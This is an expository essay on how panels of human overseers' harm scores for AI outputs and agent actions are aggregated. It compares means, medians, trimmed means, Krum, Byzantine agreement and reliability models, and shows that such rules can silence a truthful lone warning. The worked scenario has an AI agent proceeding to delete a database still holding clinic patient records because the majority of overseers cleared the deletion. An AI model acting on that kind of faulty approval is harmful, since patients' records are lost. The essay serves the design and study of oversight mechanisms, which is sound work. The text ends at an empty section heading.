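# Robust aggregation of overseers' judgements and the truthful outlier

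## Why designers make panels of overseers robust to bad reports

Organisations that build or run AI systems often ask several people whether the same output or action is harmful and, if so, how harmful. Each of these people is an overseer, and the score, label or flag they submit is a report. An aggregation rule combines the reports into one decision, and can be as simple as an average or a majority vote. Robust aggregation is the study of rules that still give a sensible answer when some reports are false because an overseer was careless, misread the instructions or was bribed.

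Most robust aggregation rules limit how far one overseer can move the result. The limit applies equally to a truthful outlier, an overseer whose report is correct but far from the others'. Anyone choosing a rule has to consider both the overseer whose report would cause a bad decision and the one whose report would prevent it, and the two may submit the same number.

### Where panels are at work

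Much of this combining happens in the labelling of training data. Guard models, which screen the messages going into and out of a chatbot, learn from examples that people have marked safe or unsafe, and these people disagree. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes one such dataset, built by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Twelve annotators labelled conversations with language models, with at least three annotators per conversation, and they agreed about 74% of the time. The team took the majority vote on safe or unsafe and trained a guard model on labels derived from it. If two annotators voted "safe" and a third voted "unsafe", the resulting label was "safe" and did not record the disagreement. *HarmThoughts* (2026) also used a majority vote, but only after eight annotators and the researchers had discussed the disagreements. The labels then served as examples for an AI model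 that labelled 56,931 sentences, so an opinion outvoted at the start was unlikely to be reflected in the later labels.

Other teams average their reviewers' scores. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports the mean of reviewers' safety scores on a scale from 0 to 3. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) had four annotators score the severity of harm, and measured ordinary human error as the distance between one annotator's score and the mean of the other three. That measure is reasonable for checking an automated grader, but it counts every departure from the group as a mistake. The median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest reports before averaging, are less common. *SP^2DPO* (2026) recommends both in case one annotator occasionally returns an extreme value, although its annotators are AI models and the numbers they supply are training settings, not judgements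 of harm.

Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, instead trained their classifier on the percentage of raters who saw each kind of harm in a text. More than 1,500 volunteers rated the Polish texts, with an average of seven or eight ratings per text. A text that 66% of raters called hateful thus gives a different training signal from one that all of them called hateful. To measure accuracy, however, the team needed a yes-or-no label, so it counted a text as harmful only when at least 60% of raters agreed.

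Panels also judge the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people scored the risk of an agent's completed tool calls from 0 to 3. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people judged 216 records of agents at work, and the reference set excludes the six on which the two disagreed.

When overseers judge live actions, they can't drop the awkward cases. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires explicit human approval before an agent does anything high-risk or irreversible. Joint approval is older than AI agents. *Set up two-party approvals*, from the payments company Stripe, explains how an account holder can make a refund or a change of bank account wait for a designated reviewer, whose refusal cancels it. In a three-person majority vote, the other two reviewers could approve the action despite one refusal.

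### What one report can do to an average

If one of *n* reports changes by *d*, the mean changes by *d*/*n*, and the formula places no limit on *d*. Suppose nine overseers all intend to give an action a score of 1, but one of them types 100. The mean is then 12 instead of 1.

In *ROPOLL*, a study of panels of AI judges, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) prove that if any share of the judging is corrupt, the mean's bias has no fixed bound, however large the panel. Their proof moves one corrupted judge's average score further away in proportion to the number of judges, which cancels the division by that number in the panel's mean. This requires scores off the scale, which AI judges sometimes produce. A form that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 10 rules them out, and one overseer on a panel of nine can then move the mean by at most 10/9, or about 1.1 points.

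When scores are bounded, the mean is most vulnerable to dishonest reports if the honest scores are close to the threshold for a decision. Suppose nine overseers score actions from 0 to 10, and the operator stops any action with a combined score of 5 or more. If the honest overseers would all give an action 4, two dishonest reports of 10 raise the mean to 5.3 and stop the action. The median, which is the middle report when all nine are in order, stays at 4 until five overseers lie. But if the honest overseers would all give 0, the mean withstands as many dishonest reports as the median, because four reports of 10 raise it only to 4.4. A single report can have unlimited influence on the mean only if the form accepts unlimited scores, so an operator should check the form before abandoning the mean for that reason.

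### Two theories of bad reports

Statisticians met the problem first, in measurements. Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), described the data as a mixture:

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

Φ is the distribution the statistician expects, here the bell curve. H is an unknown distribution, and ε is the contamination, the share of the data that comes from H instead of Φ. The task is to find the centre of Φ. For a panel, one can read Φ as the scores of competent, honest overseers, scattered around the true harm, and H as all other scores.

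Huber's solution lies between the mean and the median. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the observations, and squaring gives distant points great weight. Huber kept the square for distances below a cut-off *k* and made the penalty grow linearly beyond it. The result is the mean when *k* is infinite and approaches the median as *k* shrinks to zero.

Even moderate errors can make a mean much less precise. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reviewed error rates in industrial, medical and scientific data and concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values were "the rule rather than the exception". He also cited John Tukey's calculation that if a tenth of the observations have three times the usual spread, the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%, which is like throwing away three observations in ten. A mean that leaves out the highest and lowest 6% of observations stays above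 roughly 95% efficiency.

A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of reports that someone must corrupt to be able to move the output arbitrarily far. With nine reports, it is 1/9 for the mean and 5/9 for the median. Some authors instead use the largest share that a rule can tolerate, which gives 0 and 4/9. Scores on a 0-to-10 form can't move arbitrarily far, so the number of reports needed to reverse the decision, as in the close call above, is usually more useful.

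Computer scientists began studying the subject because of faulty hardware. A broken component may send different values to different parts of a system. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease turned this into a story about generals camped around a city, who can talk only by messenger and must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. "Byzantine" now describes a participant who can send any message, including coordinated lies.

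Their best-known result is that, with unsigned messages, withstanding *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. Three generals, for example, cannot withstand one traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare notes. Lieutenant 1 has received "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, because he sees the same messages either way. Since he must obey a loyal commander, he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever his own order says "retreat". A treacherous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by ordering one to attack and the other to retreat.

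The same limit applies to larger armies. If 3*f* generals could withstand *f* traitors, then three generals could each simulate *f* of them and withstand one traitor, which is impossible. Four generals can withstand one traitor. The three lieutenants tell each other what the commander sent them, and each takes the majority or median of the three values. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true values, so one false value can't change the result. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three values and reach the same result.

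Nine overseers who exchanged unsigned messages could thus agree in spite of two traitors, but tolerating three would require a panel of ten. Messages that nobody can forge remove this requirement. For most panels, a trusted server that collects every report also removes it, because an overseer can no longer show different scores to different colleagues. Designers must still choose a rule for combining the reports, which Lamport and colleagues discuss only briefly. They require that a few traitors should not be able to bring about a "bad plan", but decline to define one. They reason that traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could count as bad. This judges a plan by what the loyal generals believed about the enemy, so it doesn't account for a loyal general who has seen reinforcements that the others have not.

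Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, brought the two lines of work together by using medians and trimmed means to combine messages from computers that might be Byzantine. They also note that a scheme that always outputs zero is immune to bad messages but useless. A review panel that never stops anything is likewise immune to bad reports but useless as a check.

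### Three reasons an overseer stands apart

The first reason designers make panels robust to bad reports is that overseers make mistakes. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel prompts chosen for their difficulty, and the new safe-or-harmful labels matched the existing ones on only 72% of them. Where several people had labelled the same prompt, their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some differences between overseers reflect only their scoring habits. The four raters in *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, ranked categories of harm almost identically, yet their median scores ran from 2 to 4. Carelessness can also produce agreement. AWS warns that sending every agent action to human review tires reviewers until they approve without looking. Such approvals make a majority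 look more reliable than it is.

The second reason is that overseers may act in bad faith. An overseer may want a product to launch or a rival's product to stall, or may have taken a bribe, and several overseers may coordinate. A compromised overseer is one whose reports may be false for any of these reasons or through carelessness. Byzantine models are built for the worst case. Yin and colleagues let the bad participants know the whole system and collude, which makes the guarantees strong but doesn't estimate how often anyone cheats.

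The third is that the overseer has seen something the others have not. In *DisaBench*, raters gave their highest scores to the categories of harm that matched their own disability, but the scores don't show whether this reflects knowledge or only greater sensitivity. The disputed cases are better evidence. Two annotators judged each AI response, and a fifth rater ruled on the 143 responses where they differed, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. Those 57 make up nearly half of all the responses finally labelled harmful. The fifth rater's ruling was only one more opinion, but if the researchers had dropped the disagreements, they would have lost all 57.

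Some disagreements fit none of these reasons. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes failures to follow the task from ambiguous policies and from differences in values, with examples from AI annotators. People who disagree about how frank a chatbot should be about sex may all have the facts right. But whether a command will erase a customer's records is a factual question, so an overseer can be right or wrong about it.

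Neither theory's definitions mention truthful outliers. Huber's H covers everything from outside the expected distribution, whether it is a slipped decimal point or a sighting of something real. Lamport and colleagues define "loyal" as following the algorithm, so a loyal general may be quite wrong about the enemy. A truthful outlier also counts as loyal. The protocol delivers her report intact to every loyal colleague, and then the majority or the median overrides it.

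The statistician Hampel wrote that robust methods deal with the bulk of the data, and he preferred to set outliers aside for separate treatment rather than discard them. He said the methods do not apply to estimating average income, where the extreme values are real and the tails need special care. A rare, severe harm seems more like a very large income than a recording error such as a misplaced decimal point.

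### A panel of nine

Suppose that an AI agent asks to delete a database which its notes describe as unused. Nine overseers score the harm of the planned action from 0 to 10, and the operator pauses the action if the combined score is 5 or more. The reports, in ascending order, are:

0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 9

The ninth overseer is right, because she knows that a clinic still keeps its patient records there. The other eight gave honest scores based on the agent's notes, which do not mention the clinic.

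The usual guarantees do not cover this panel. Acharya and colleagues assume that competent judges' scores centre on the truth and that less than half of the judging is corrupt. If the true score is 9, the eight low scores are wrong because the overseers who gave them all lack the same fact. The panel could have given the same nine scores if the database were unused and the ninth overseer were a saboteur, so no rule that uses only the scores can tell the two situations apart. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all below 5, so the agent deletes the database.

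## What each robust rule does with one deviating report

The nine scores for the database deletion were 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 9, and the operator pauses the agent at a combined score of 5. The usual rules all give results well below 5. They differ in how much the ninth overseer's score raises the result, and in how many other overseers would have to give similarly high scores before the agent was paused.

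### The mean, the median and the trimmed mean

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the reports. The mean is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

which for this panel is 21/9, or 2.33. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that one participant can force any weighted sum of reports to any value she likes. She takes the value she wants, subtracts what everyone else contributes, and divides the remainder by her own weight. Here each weight is 1/9 and the other eight scores add up to 12, so the ninth overseer would need to report 9 × 5 − 12 = 33 to reach the pause line. The form stops at 10, and a 10 from her gives only 2.44. Going back to the plain mean would therefore not have saved the patient records. On this scale a lone 9 tips the mean only if the other eight scores already average 4.5 or more.

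The median is the fifth report in order, which is 2. Given her eight colleagues' scores, any whole-number score of 2 or more from the ninth overseer gives a median of 2, and a score of 0 or 1 gives a median of 1.

With x₍₁₎ for the lowest report and x₍ₙ₎ for the highest, a trimmed mean that drops *f* reports at each end is

(x₍f+1₎ + … + x₍n−f₎) / (n − 2f)

Yin and colleagues write the same rule with a share β of the reports in place of the count *f*. For *f* = 1, the rule drops the 0 and the 9, and the other seven reports average 12/7, or 1.71. If the ninth overseer had reported 2, the rule would have dropped her colleague's 3 as the highest score, and the result would have been 1.57. Reporting 9 rather than 2 therefore raises the result by 0.14, but only because it puts the colleague's 3 back into the average. Any score of 3 or more from her has the same effect. The lowest result she could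 cause is 1.29, so her report can move the result by at most 0.43 points, compared with 1.11 under the mean.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum for training a model across many computers. Each computer, or worker, proposes a vector, a long list of adjustments to the model's internal numbers, and a server has to combine the proposals. The designers wanted to pick one worker's proposal instead of blending them all. Two colluding workers can defeat the obvious way of doing this, which is to pick the proposal with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an extremely distant vector, which drags the average of all the proposals away from the honest ones. The other proposes exactly that average, which always has the smallest total.

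Krum blocks this trick by leaving distant proposals out of the sum. For *n* reports and *f* assumed traitors, each report gets the score

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 reports closest to xᵢ

and the output is the report with the lowest score. The proof requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so a panel of nine can assume up to three traitors.

With one assumed traitor, Krum adds up the squared distances from each of the nine scores to its six nearest neighbours. A score of 1 has two neighbours at distance 0 and four at distance 1, for a total of 4. A score of 2 also gets 4, the 0 and the 3 get 15 each, and the 9 gets 311. Blanchard and colleagues break the tie for lowest total in favour of the worker with the smallest identifier, so whether the output is 1 or 2 depends on who comes first in the list. If the ninth overseer had reported 2 instead of 9, then 2 would have won outright, so her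 warning of serious harm can lower the panel's score from 2 to 1.

The table compares the four rules. Its last column shows how many overseers, including the ninth, would have to report 9 before the agent paused. For the mean and the trimmed mean, the number depends on which colleagues change their scores.

| Rule | Result if the ninth overseer reports 9 | Result if she reports 2 | Reports of 9 needed for a pause |
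|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.33 | 1.56 | 4 or 5 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, one report cut at each end | 1.71 | 1.57 | 4 or 5 |
| Krum, one assumed traitor | 1 or 2 (tie) | 2 | 5 |

### Approximate agreement

Computers that must agree on a common number, such as the time on their clocks, face a similar problem but have no trusted server. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) gives a method that works in rounds. Every machine sends its current value to all the others. Each machine then drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values, keeps the smallest remaining value and every *f*-th one after it, and adopts their average as its new value. If messages arrive on time and there are at least 3*f* + 1 machines, each round at least halves the spread of the honest machines' values.

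With *f* = 2, the panel's scores shrink to 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. The method then averages the first, third and fifth of these, which gives 1.67.

Dolev and colleagues require the honest machines to end up close together (agreement), and each to end up within the range of the honest machines' starting values (validity). All nine overseers were honest, so their range runs from 0 to 9. Results of 1.67 and 9 are both valid, so ignoring an honest outlier violates neither requirement.

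The validity condition has to hold whichever participants are faulty. If the ninth overseer were faulty, the honest range would end at 3, so a valid result could not exceed 3. The rule receives the same nine numbers whether or not that overseer is faulty, so the limit applies in both cases. Any rule that guarantees validity against one faulty overseer therefore cannot return more than the second-highest report, and against *f* faulty overseers it cannot return more than the (*f* + 1)-th highest. An operator who wants one overseer's score to be enough to stop an action has to give up the validity condition.

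### Capping what any voter can change

Online platforms have a further difficulty because only a few people review any one item. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) is intended for human judgements, including content moderation and scientific peer review. The median gives no protection when only one person has scored an item, because that person's score is the median.

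They propose a property called *L*-Lipschitz resilience: removing any one voter's scores may change each item's result by at most *L*. It follows that *F* malicious voters can shift a result by at most *F* × *L*. Neither the mean nor the median has this property for any *L*. Their replacement for the median is the number *z* that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − xᵢ|

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The term in front pulls the result towards 0, more strongly when *L* is small. For the clinic panel, the result is 1 if *L* = 1 and 2 if *L* is 2 or more.

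The property sets a maximum on each voter's influence but no minimum. If only the ninth overseer has reviewed an action, her report of 9 gives a result of *L*, as long as *L* is below 9. If *m* overseers have reviewed it and all report 9, the result is *m* × *L*, up to 9. At *L* = 1, it takes five overseers reporting 9, with nobody disagreeing, to reach the pause line. At *L* = 5, the ninth overseer could reach it alone, but so could a saboteur.

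The starting point of 0 deserves as much attention as *L*. On a harm scale, 0 means harmless, so an action that almost nobody has reviewed gets a score of almost harmless. An operator could shift the scale so that the starting point is above the pause line. It would then take several overseers to clear an action, rather than to stop it.

Allouah and colleagues also build a rule that returns the plain mean when there are enough voters. It computes a regularised median, then moves any score too far from that median closer to it. The allowed distance grows with the number of voters. With *L* = 1 and scores from 0 to 10, their theorem guarantees that the rule returns the plain mean for 80 or more voters. With nine voters, it lowers the 9 to 3.25 and returns 1.69.

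### Rules that learn from disagreement

All the rules so far treat each action separately. Others keep a running estimate of each overseer's reliability. The classic method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when several observers may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

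In their model every overseer *j* has a table Cⱼ(k, l), the probability that she gives label *l* when the true label is *k*. If πₖ is the overall share of cases whose true label is *k*, then for a case with labels l₁, …, lₙ

P(truth is k) ∝ πₖ × C₁(k, l₁) × … × Cₙ(k, lₙ)

The true labels and the tables each have to be worked out from the other, so the algorithm alternates between them, as described in *CrowdAgent* (2025), a paper on a data-labelling system. One step estimates the probable true label of each case from the current tables. The other recalculates each overseer's table by comparing that overseer's labels with those estimates. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing much. The first estimates often come from a majority vote.

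Suppose that nine overseers label 100 actions. Eighty are harmless, and nobody flags them. Ten are obviously harmful, and everybody flags them. The last ten are also harmful, but only the ninth overseer flags them, because recognising the harm requires access to the clinic's systems, which only she has. The majority vote marks ten actions as harmful and 90 as harmless. Judged against those labels, the ninth overseer appears to have raised ten false alarms among the 90 actions marked harmless, an error rate of 11%, while her colleagues appear to have made no mistakes. In fact she labelled every action correctly, and each of her colleagues missed half of the harmful ones.

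Further rounds don't correct this. The colleagues' estimated miss rate is zero, so the formula gives each of the ten disputed actions zero probability of being harmful. In practice programmers keep the rates slightly above zero, but that changes little, because the formula multiplies eight small numbers. It treats the eight overseers' silences as independent pieces of evidence, although all eight may have relied on the same notes.

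Some users start from checked answers instead of a majority vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combines the labels of two AI classifiers, used 400 human-labelled examples to set the initial tables. On a harm panel, checked examples would help the ninth overseer only if they included the kind of harm that she alone recognises.

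Dawid–Skene works better when errors are more scattered. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators and compared the method with a majority vote and a vote weighted by reliability. With five experts, seven mediocre annotators and no saboteurs, Dawid–Skene recovered 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more of the true labels than either alternative. When annotators made different kinds of error on different classes, its lead over the majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points, because it estimates a separate error rate for each class. This would help on a harm panel, where an overseer may rarely raise false alarms but still miss many harms.

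The Dawid–Skene model fits a graded harm score less well than a yes-or-no label. *AGORA* (2026), a study of how to combine AI judges of uneven reliability, points out that the model's discrete classes misdescribe a quality that varies continuously, and derives a lower bound on the method's error in that case.

Simpler schemes score disagreement directly. *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) describes a method for removing malicious workers before combining the labels. On each task where workers disagree, every worker receives a penalty of 1 divided by the number of workers who gave the same label. A worker's overall penalty is the average over their disputed tasks. If one worker on a panel of nine dissents and the other eight agree, the dissenter gets a penalty of 1 and the others get 1/8 each.

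Suppose nine overseers review ten disputed actions, each with exactly one dissenter. The ninth overseer dissents on three of them, and seven colleagues dissent once each. Her average penalty is 0.39, theirs is 0.21, and the one colleague who never dissents gets 0.125. If the operator filters out the overseer with the worst reputation, the operator removes her first, whether her three flags were right or wrong. Each further dissent brings her average closer to 1. When every dispute is a lone flag, an overseer who approves everything without looking gets the best possible reputation.

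Jagabathula and colleagues also offer a stricter version for adversaries who adapt their behaviour. For each disputed task, it penalises one representative from each side, spreading the penalties as evenly as possible. A lone dissenter has nobody to share them with, so if she raises ten lone flags, she receives ten penalties, while her eight colleagues share another ten.

If there are no adversaries and each worker has a fixed chance of being right on every task, the scheme almost certainly gives more reliable workers lower penalties when there are enough workers per task. Jagabathula and colleagues expect honest workers to agree with the majority more often than not. That expectation is plausible for routine labelling, but it fails for harms that most of the panel cannot recognise.

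*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to the evaluation of language models. It adjusts the trust placed in each evaluator according to how far that evaluator's scores deviate, as a lighter substitute for a full Dawid–Skene model. A reputation based on whether overseers were right, once someone has checked the facts, would not penalize a truthful outlier for deviating.

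### The case for robust rules

Designers have good reasons to accept some of these losses. Failed reports are common, at least among AI judges. Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 openly available models and counted how often a model's answer was unreadable and their software recorded zeros instead. The average rate was 0.6% on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, and the smallest model failed on 33% of one multilingual set. When they deliberately corrupted the scores with values far outside the scale, the mean's error grew to between ten and a thousand times that of their robust alternative.

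That alternative, the geometric median, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. For a single score it is the ordinary median, but it differs when each judge scores several qualities at once. Suppose the truth is (2.5, 2.5) on two scales from 0 to 5 and a faulty judge reports (0, 5). Each number is possible alone, but the pair lies far from the other judges' pairs, so the geometric median gives it little weight. The geometric median beat the mean by about 19% against corruption of this kind, but the mean did better when the judges were merely imprecise.

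The accuracy guarantee depends on how many reports are close to the truth. If a share 1 − α of the reports lie within a distance *r* of it, the geometric median lies within

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

for any α below one half. When eight of nine judges are within 1 point of the truth, the error is at most about 1.01 points, whatever the ninth reports. For the clinic panel, where the truth is 9, the best the formula can promise is an error of no more than about 8 points, and the median's actual error is 7.

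Recording unreadable answers as zeros also creates a practical problem, because zero means "harmless" on a harm scale and each of these answers therefore counts as a vote to proceed. A median is robust to a few such votes, but leaving out the unreadable answers is safer.

The strongest theoretical support for trimming comes from Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*. Their opening example is five judges scoring an athlete, some of whom may have been bribed to raise or lower the score. In their model the truth is either 0 or 1, and each expert reports "high" or "low". Up to *k* experts are adversaries who know the truth, see everyone's reports and can collude. Guo and Kong look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the rule's extra loss compared with someone who knows how the honest experts' information relates to the truth and combines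 those experts' reports perfectly.

The best rule depends on the measure of loss. If the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and truth, the best rule is the trimmed mean that drops *k* reports at each end. If the loss is the squared difference, the best rule gives a forecast that is constant up to *k* "high" reports, rises in a straight line, and is constant again from *n* − *k* onwards. If the rule must output a decision and not a probability, the best one drops *k* reports at each end and follows one of the remaining experts at random. These results hold only if the share of adversaries is below a limit that depends on how informative the experts' reports are.

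With nine overseers, one of whom may be an adversary, all three rules give the same result whether one overseer raises a flag or none does. If one overseer reports "high" and eight report "low", the trimmed mean drops the "high" and one "low", then averages the seven remaining "lows".

Ignoring a lone flag can therefore be provably optimal, but the proof assumes that the experts are symmetric, meaning that each has the same chance of a correct signal, as if they all used the same type of instrument. The ninth overseer on the clinic panel has access that the others lack, so the assumption does not hold for that panel. Both loss measures also penalize a missed harm and a false alarm equally, and few operators deciding whether to delete patient records would weigh them that way. For broader kinds of information, Guo and Kong report negative results, in which a small group of adversaries can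 do serious damage.

### Choosing how many traitors to assume

The trimmed mean, Krum and approximate agreement all need a value for *f*, which the operator rarely knows. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what happens when the guess is wrong. In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model on their own private data and send only their updates to a server. Here *f* is the true number of Byzantine clients and *f̂* is the number the designer assumes.

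If *f̂* is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large, since the surplus false reports survive the trimming. If *f̂* is high enough, the best achievable bound on the squared error is proportional to

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

times the variance of the honest reports. With nine participants who are all honest, this factor is 1/8 when the designer assumes one traitor and 4/5 when the designer assumes four. The median has no such setting, but in that situation its factor is 4/5 as well, so it costs as much as the most suspicious choice.

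Chen and colleagues tested this with 16 clients who trained an image classifier using a trimmed mean. None of the clients was Byzantine, but raising *f̂*, the assumed number of Byzantine clients, from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from 65.61% to 43.38% when the clients held very different mixtures of images. When they held similar mixtures, accuracy fell only from 80.24% to 77.87%.

Assuming too few traitors reduced accuracy more than assuming too many. When four clients sent random noise and the others held very different images, accuracy was 11.46% at *f̂* = 3, close to random guessing among ten classes, and 54.58% at *f̂* = 4. It fell to 43.69% at *f̂* = 7. A designer who is unsure of the number of traitors should therefore overestimate it, but by as little as possible.

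That advice is about staying close to the average of the honest reports, which is only 2.33 for the clinic panel. With zero, one, two, three and four assumed traitors, the trimmed mean is 2.33, 1.71, 1.60, 1.67 and 2. No setting lets the ninth overseer's report stop the deletion, because even a perfect estimate of the honest average would allow it.

### Honest clients with rare images

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan et al., 2020) examined what robust rules do to honest participants who hold unusual information. In the paper, an attacker wanted a shared image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The standard training images included no planes in that airline's colours, which meant that few honest updates would counteract the false label.

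In one experiment, researchers divided the Southwest images between the attacker and ten honest clients and recorded whose updates the server accepted. Krum never selected an update from the attacker or from any of the ten honest clients. Multi-Krum, a variant that accepts several updates per round, sometimes accepted updates from the honest clients, but only when more than one of them took part in the same round.

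In a second experiment, one honest client among 90 held 588 extra images of planes from another airline, WOW, all correctly labelled as airplanes. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned from the honest client, but the attack also succeeded.

Krum did not stop every attacker. When the attacker limited how far the malicious update was from the shared model, the update passed every defence that Wang and colleagues tried. Krum could make such an attack stronger by accepting the malicious update and ignoring honest ones. An attacker who knows the rule can make its update more like the others, but an honest client with rare data has no reason to do so.

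These experiments concern machine learning clients, not people, so they don't show how often a panel of overseers would lose a correct warning. A client's update combines everything it has learned into millions of numbers, while an overseer answers one question about one action. She can also give a reason that a colleague can check, such as the name of the clinic that still uses the database, but none of the rules above takes reasons as input.

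## Why reports alone cannot separate a truthful outlier from a liar

All the rules compared so far use only the overseers' reports. Any other rule of this kind that would have saved the patient records would also have let a liar stop harmless actions.

### A limit on liars also limits witnesses

Suppose that changing any one report to any other value moves a rule's output by at most *L*. The rule's output depends only on the reports, not on whether they are true, so the same limit applies to a truthful report. Allouah and colleagues define a similar property, *L*-Lipschitz resilience, which limits the effect of removing a voter to *L*. Changing a report is equivalent to removing it and adding another, so their property limits the effect of a change to 2*L*.

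If the ninth overseer had scored the deletion 2, the panel's mean would have been 1.56. For her 9 to raise the result to the pause line of 5 instead, the aggregation rule would have to let one report move it by 3.44. A saboteur with the same influence could then pause any action that the other eight scored as they scored this one. An operator may accept that risk, but cannot allow honest overseers more influence than liars without knowing which are which. Resnick and Sami proved that this trade-off between heeding honest outliers and resisting liars loses information in recommender systems.

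### Two worlds, one set of reports

In one world, the ninth overseer is right about the clinic's records. In the other, the database is unused, and she reports 9 only to delay the project. Her eight colleagues give the same scores in both worlds because they rely on the agent's notes, which are identical. The rule therefore receives the same nine numbers and must give the same answer, so it either raises a false alarm in the second world by pausing the agent or misses the harm in the first by not pausing it.

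Randomness only moves error from one world to the other. A rule that pauses with probability *p* misses the harm with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and raises a false alarm with probability *p* in the second, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. The true harm is 9 in the first world and 0 in the second, so a rule that outputs a score must be off by at least 4.5 points in one of them. The median, at 2, is off by 7 points in the first world and by 2 in the second.

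Adding overseers doesn't help if they all read the same notes, because ninety more would add ninety low scores whether the dissenter is truthful or lying. Attaching names to the scores doesn't help either, unless the operator knows something about the people, because the dissenter is the same person in both cases.

The argument requires that a liar can submit whatever a truthful overseer would submit. This is clearly true when the report is a number on a form, and it may remain true under stricter procedures. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a class of convex learning problems, an attacker who can steer the shared model to a chosen target by sending arbitrary messages can also get as close to that target as desired by following the training procedure exactly but feeding it invented data.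 Similarly, an audit confirming that an overseer followed every step would not expose an invented observation. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that where there is no clear ground truth, as in content moderation, a user who supplies invented data can always claim to be honest, and discarding outliers may mean rejecting the views of a minority.

The argument doesn't establish how likely either world is. If overseers at some company almost never lie, an operator there could believe every lone flag and seldom be deceived. But the operator would have to learn that they almost never lie from something other than the nine reports.

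### The lower bound

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) turned this argument into a theorem about federated learning. They start with a worker whose update looks "weird". The server cannot tell whether the worker is malicious or has rare and valuable data.

Each worker *i* has a loss function fᵢ(x), which measures how badly a model *x* fits that worker's data. The server wants to minimise f(x), the average loss of the good workers, without knowing who they are. The gradient ∇fᵢ(x) describes how the loss changes as the model changes, and so which adjustment would suit worker *i*. Honest workers with different data have different gradients. The paper calls this heterogeneity and limits it with a number ζ²:

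average over good workers j of ‖∇fⱼ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ², for every x

When each overseer submits one score, the equivalent quantity is the variance of the honest scores. On the clinic panel, this variance is 6.2 if all nine overseers are honest and 0.75 if only the ninth is lying. An operator who assumes in advance that honest scores have a variance of at most 1 is therefore also assuming that the ninth overseer is lying.

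Let δ be the share of workers that may be Byzantine. Theorem III states that for any training algorithm there are loss functions for which

E[f(output) − f*] ≥ Ω(δζ²/μ) and E‖∇f(output)‖² ≥ Ω(δζ²)

Here f* is the lowest possible average loss, E averages over any random choices by the algorithm, and Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". The loss functions are smooth and bowl-shaped, with curvature at least μ, which normally makes them easy to minimise.

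The proof uses two worlds. In the first, everyone is honest. A share δ of the workers has the loss (μ/2)x² − (ζ/√δ)x, and the rest have (μ/2)x². The average loss is lowest at x = ζ√δ/μ. In the second world, the workers in the first group are Byzantine and only pretend to have their loss functions, so the honest loss is lowest at x = 0. The server receives the same functions both times. Its output must therefore be at least ζ√δ/(2μ), half the gap, away from one of the two best answers, which costs at least δζ²/(8μ) in extra loss. (The paper prints 4 instead of 8, but the theorem holds with either constant.)

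The theorem assumes that the server has no independent way to learn who is good. It allows the algorithm to use the complete loss functions, so more computing power or longer training would not remove the error. It is a worst-case result, so it proves that hard cases exist but not that they occur in every training run.

Finally, the theorem is too optimistic for a harm panel because it defines the best answer as the one that suits the honest workers on average. With eight scores of 0 and one of 9, the honest average is 1 if the ninth overseer is honest and 0 if she is lying, so the proof guarantees only that the error will be at least half a point in one of the two worlds. But if she alone knows about the clinic, the right answer in the world where she is honest is 9, and the gap between the worlds is nine points.

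### What robustness requires in a single round

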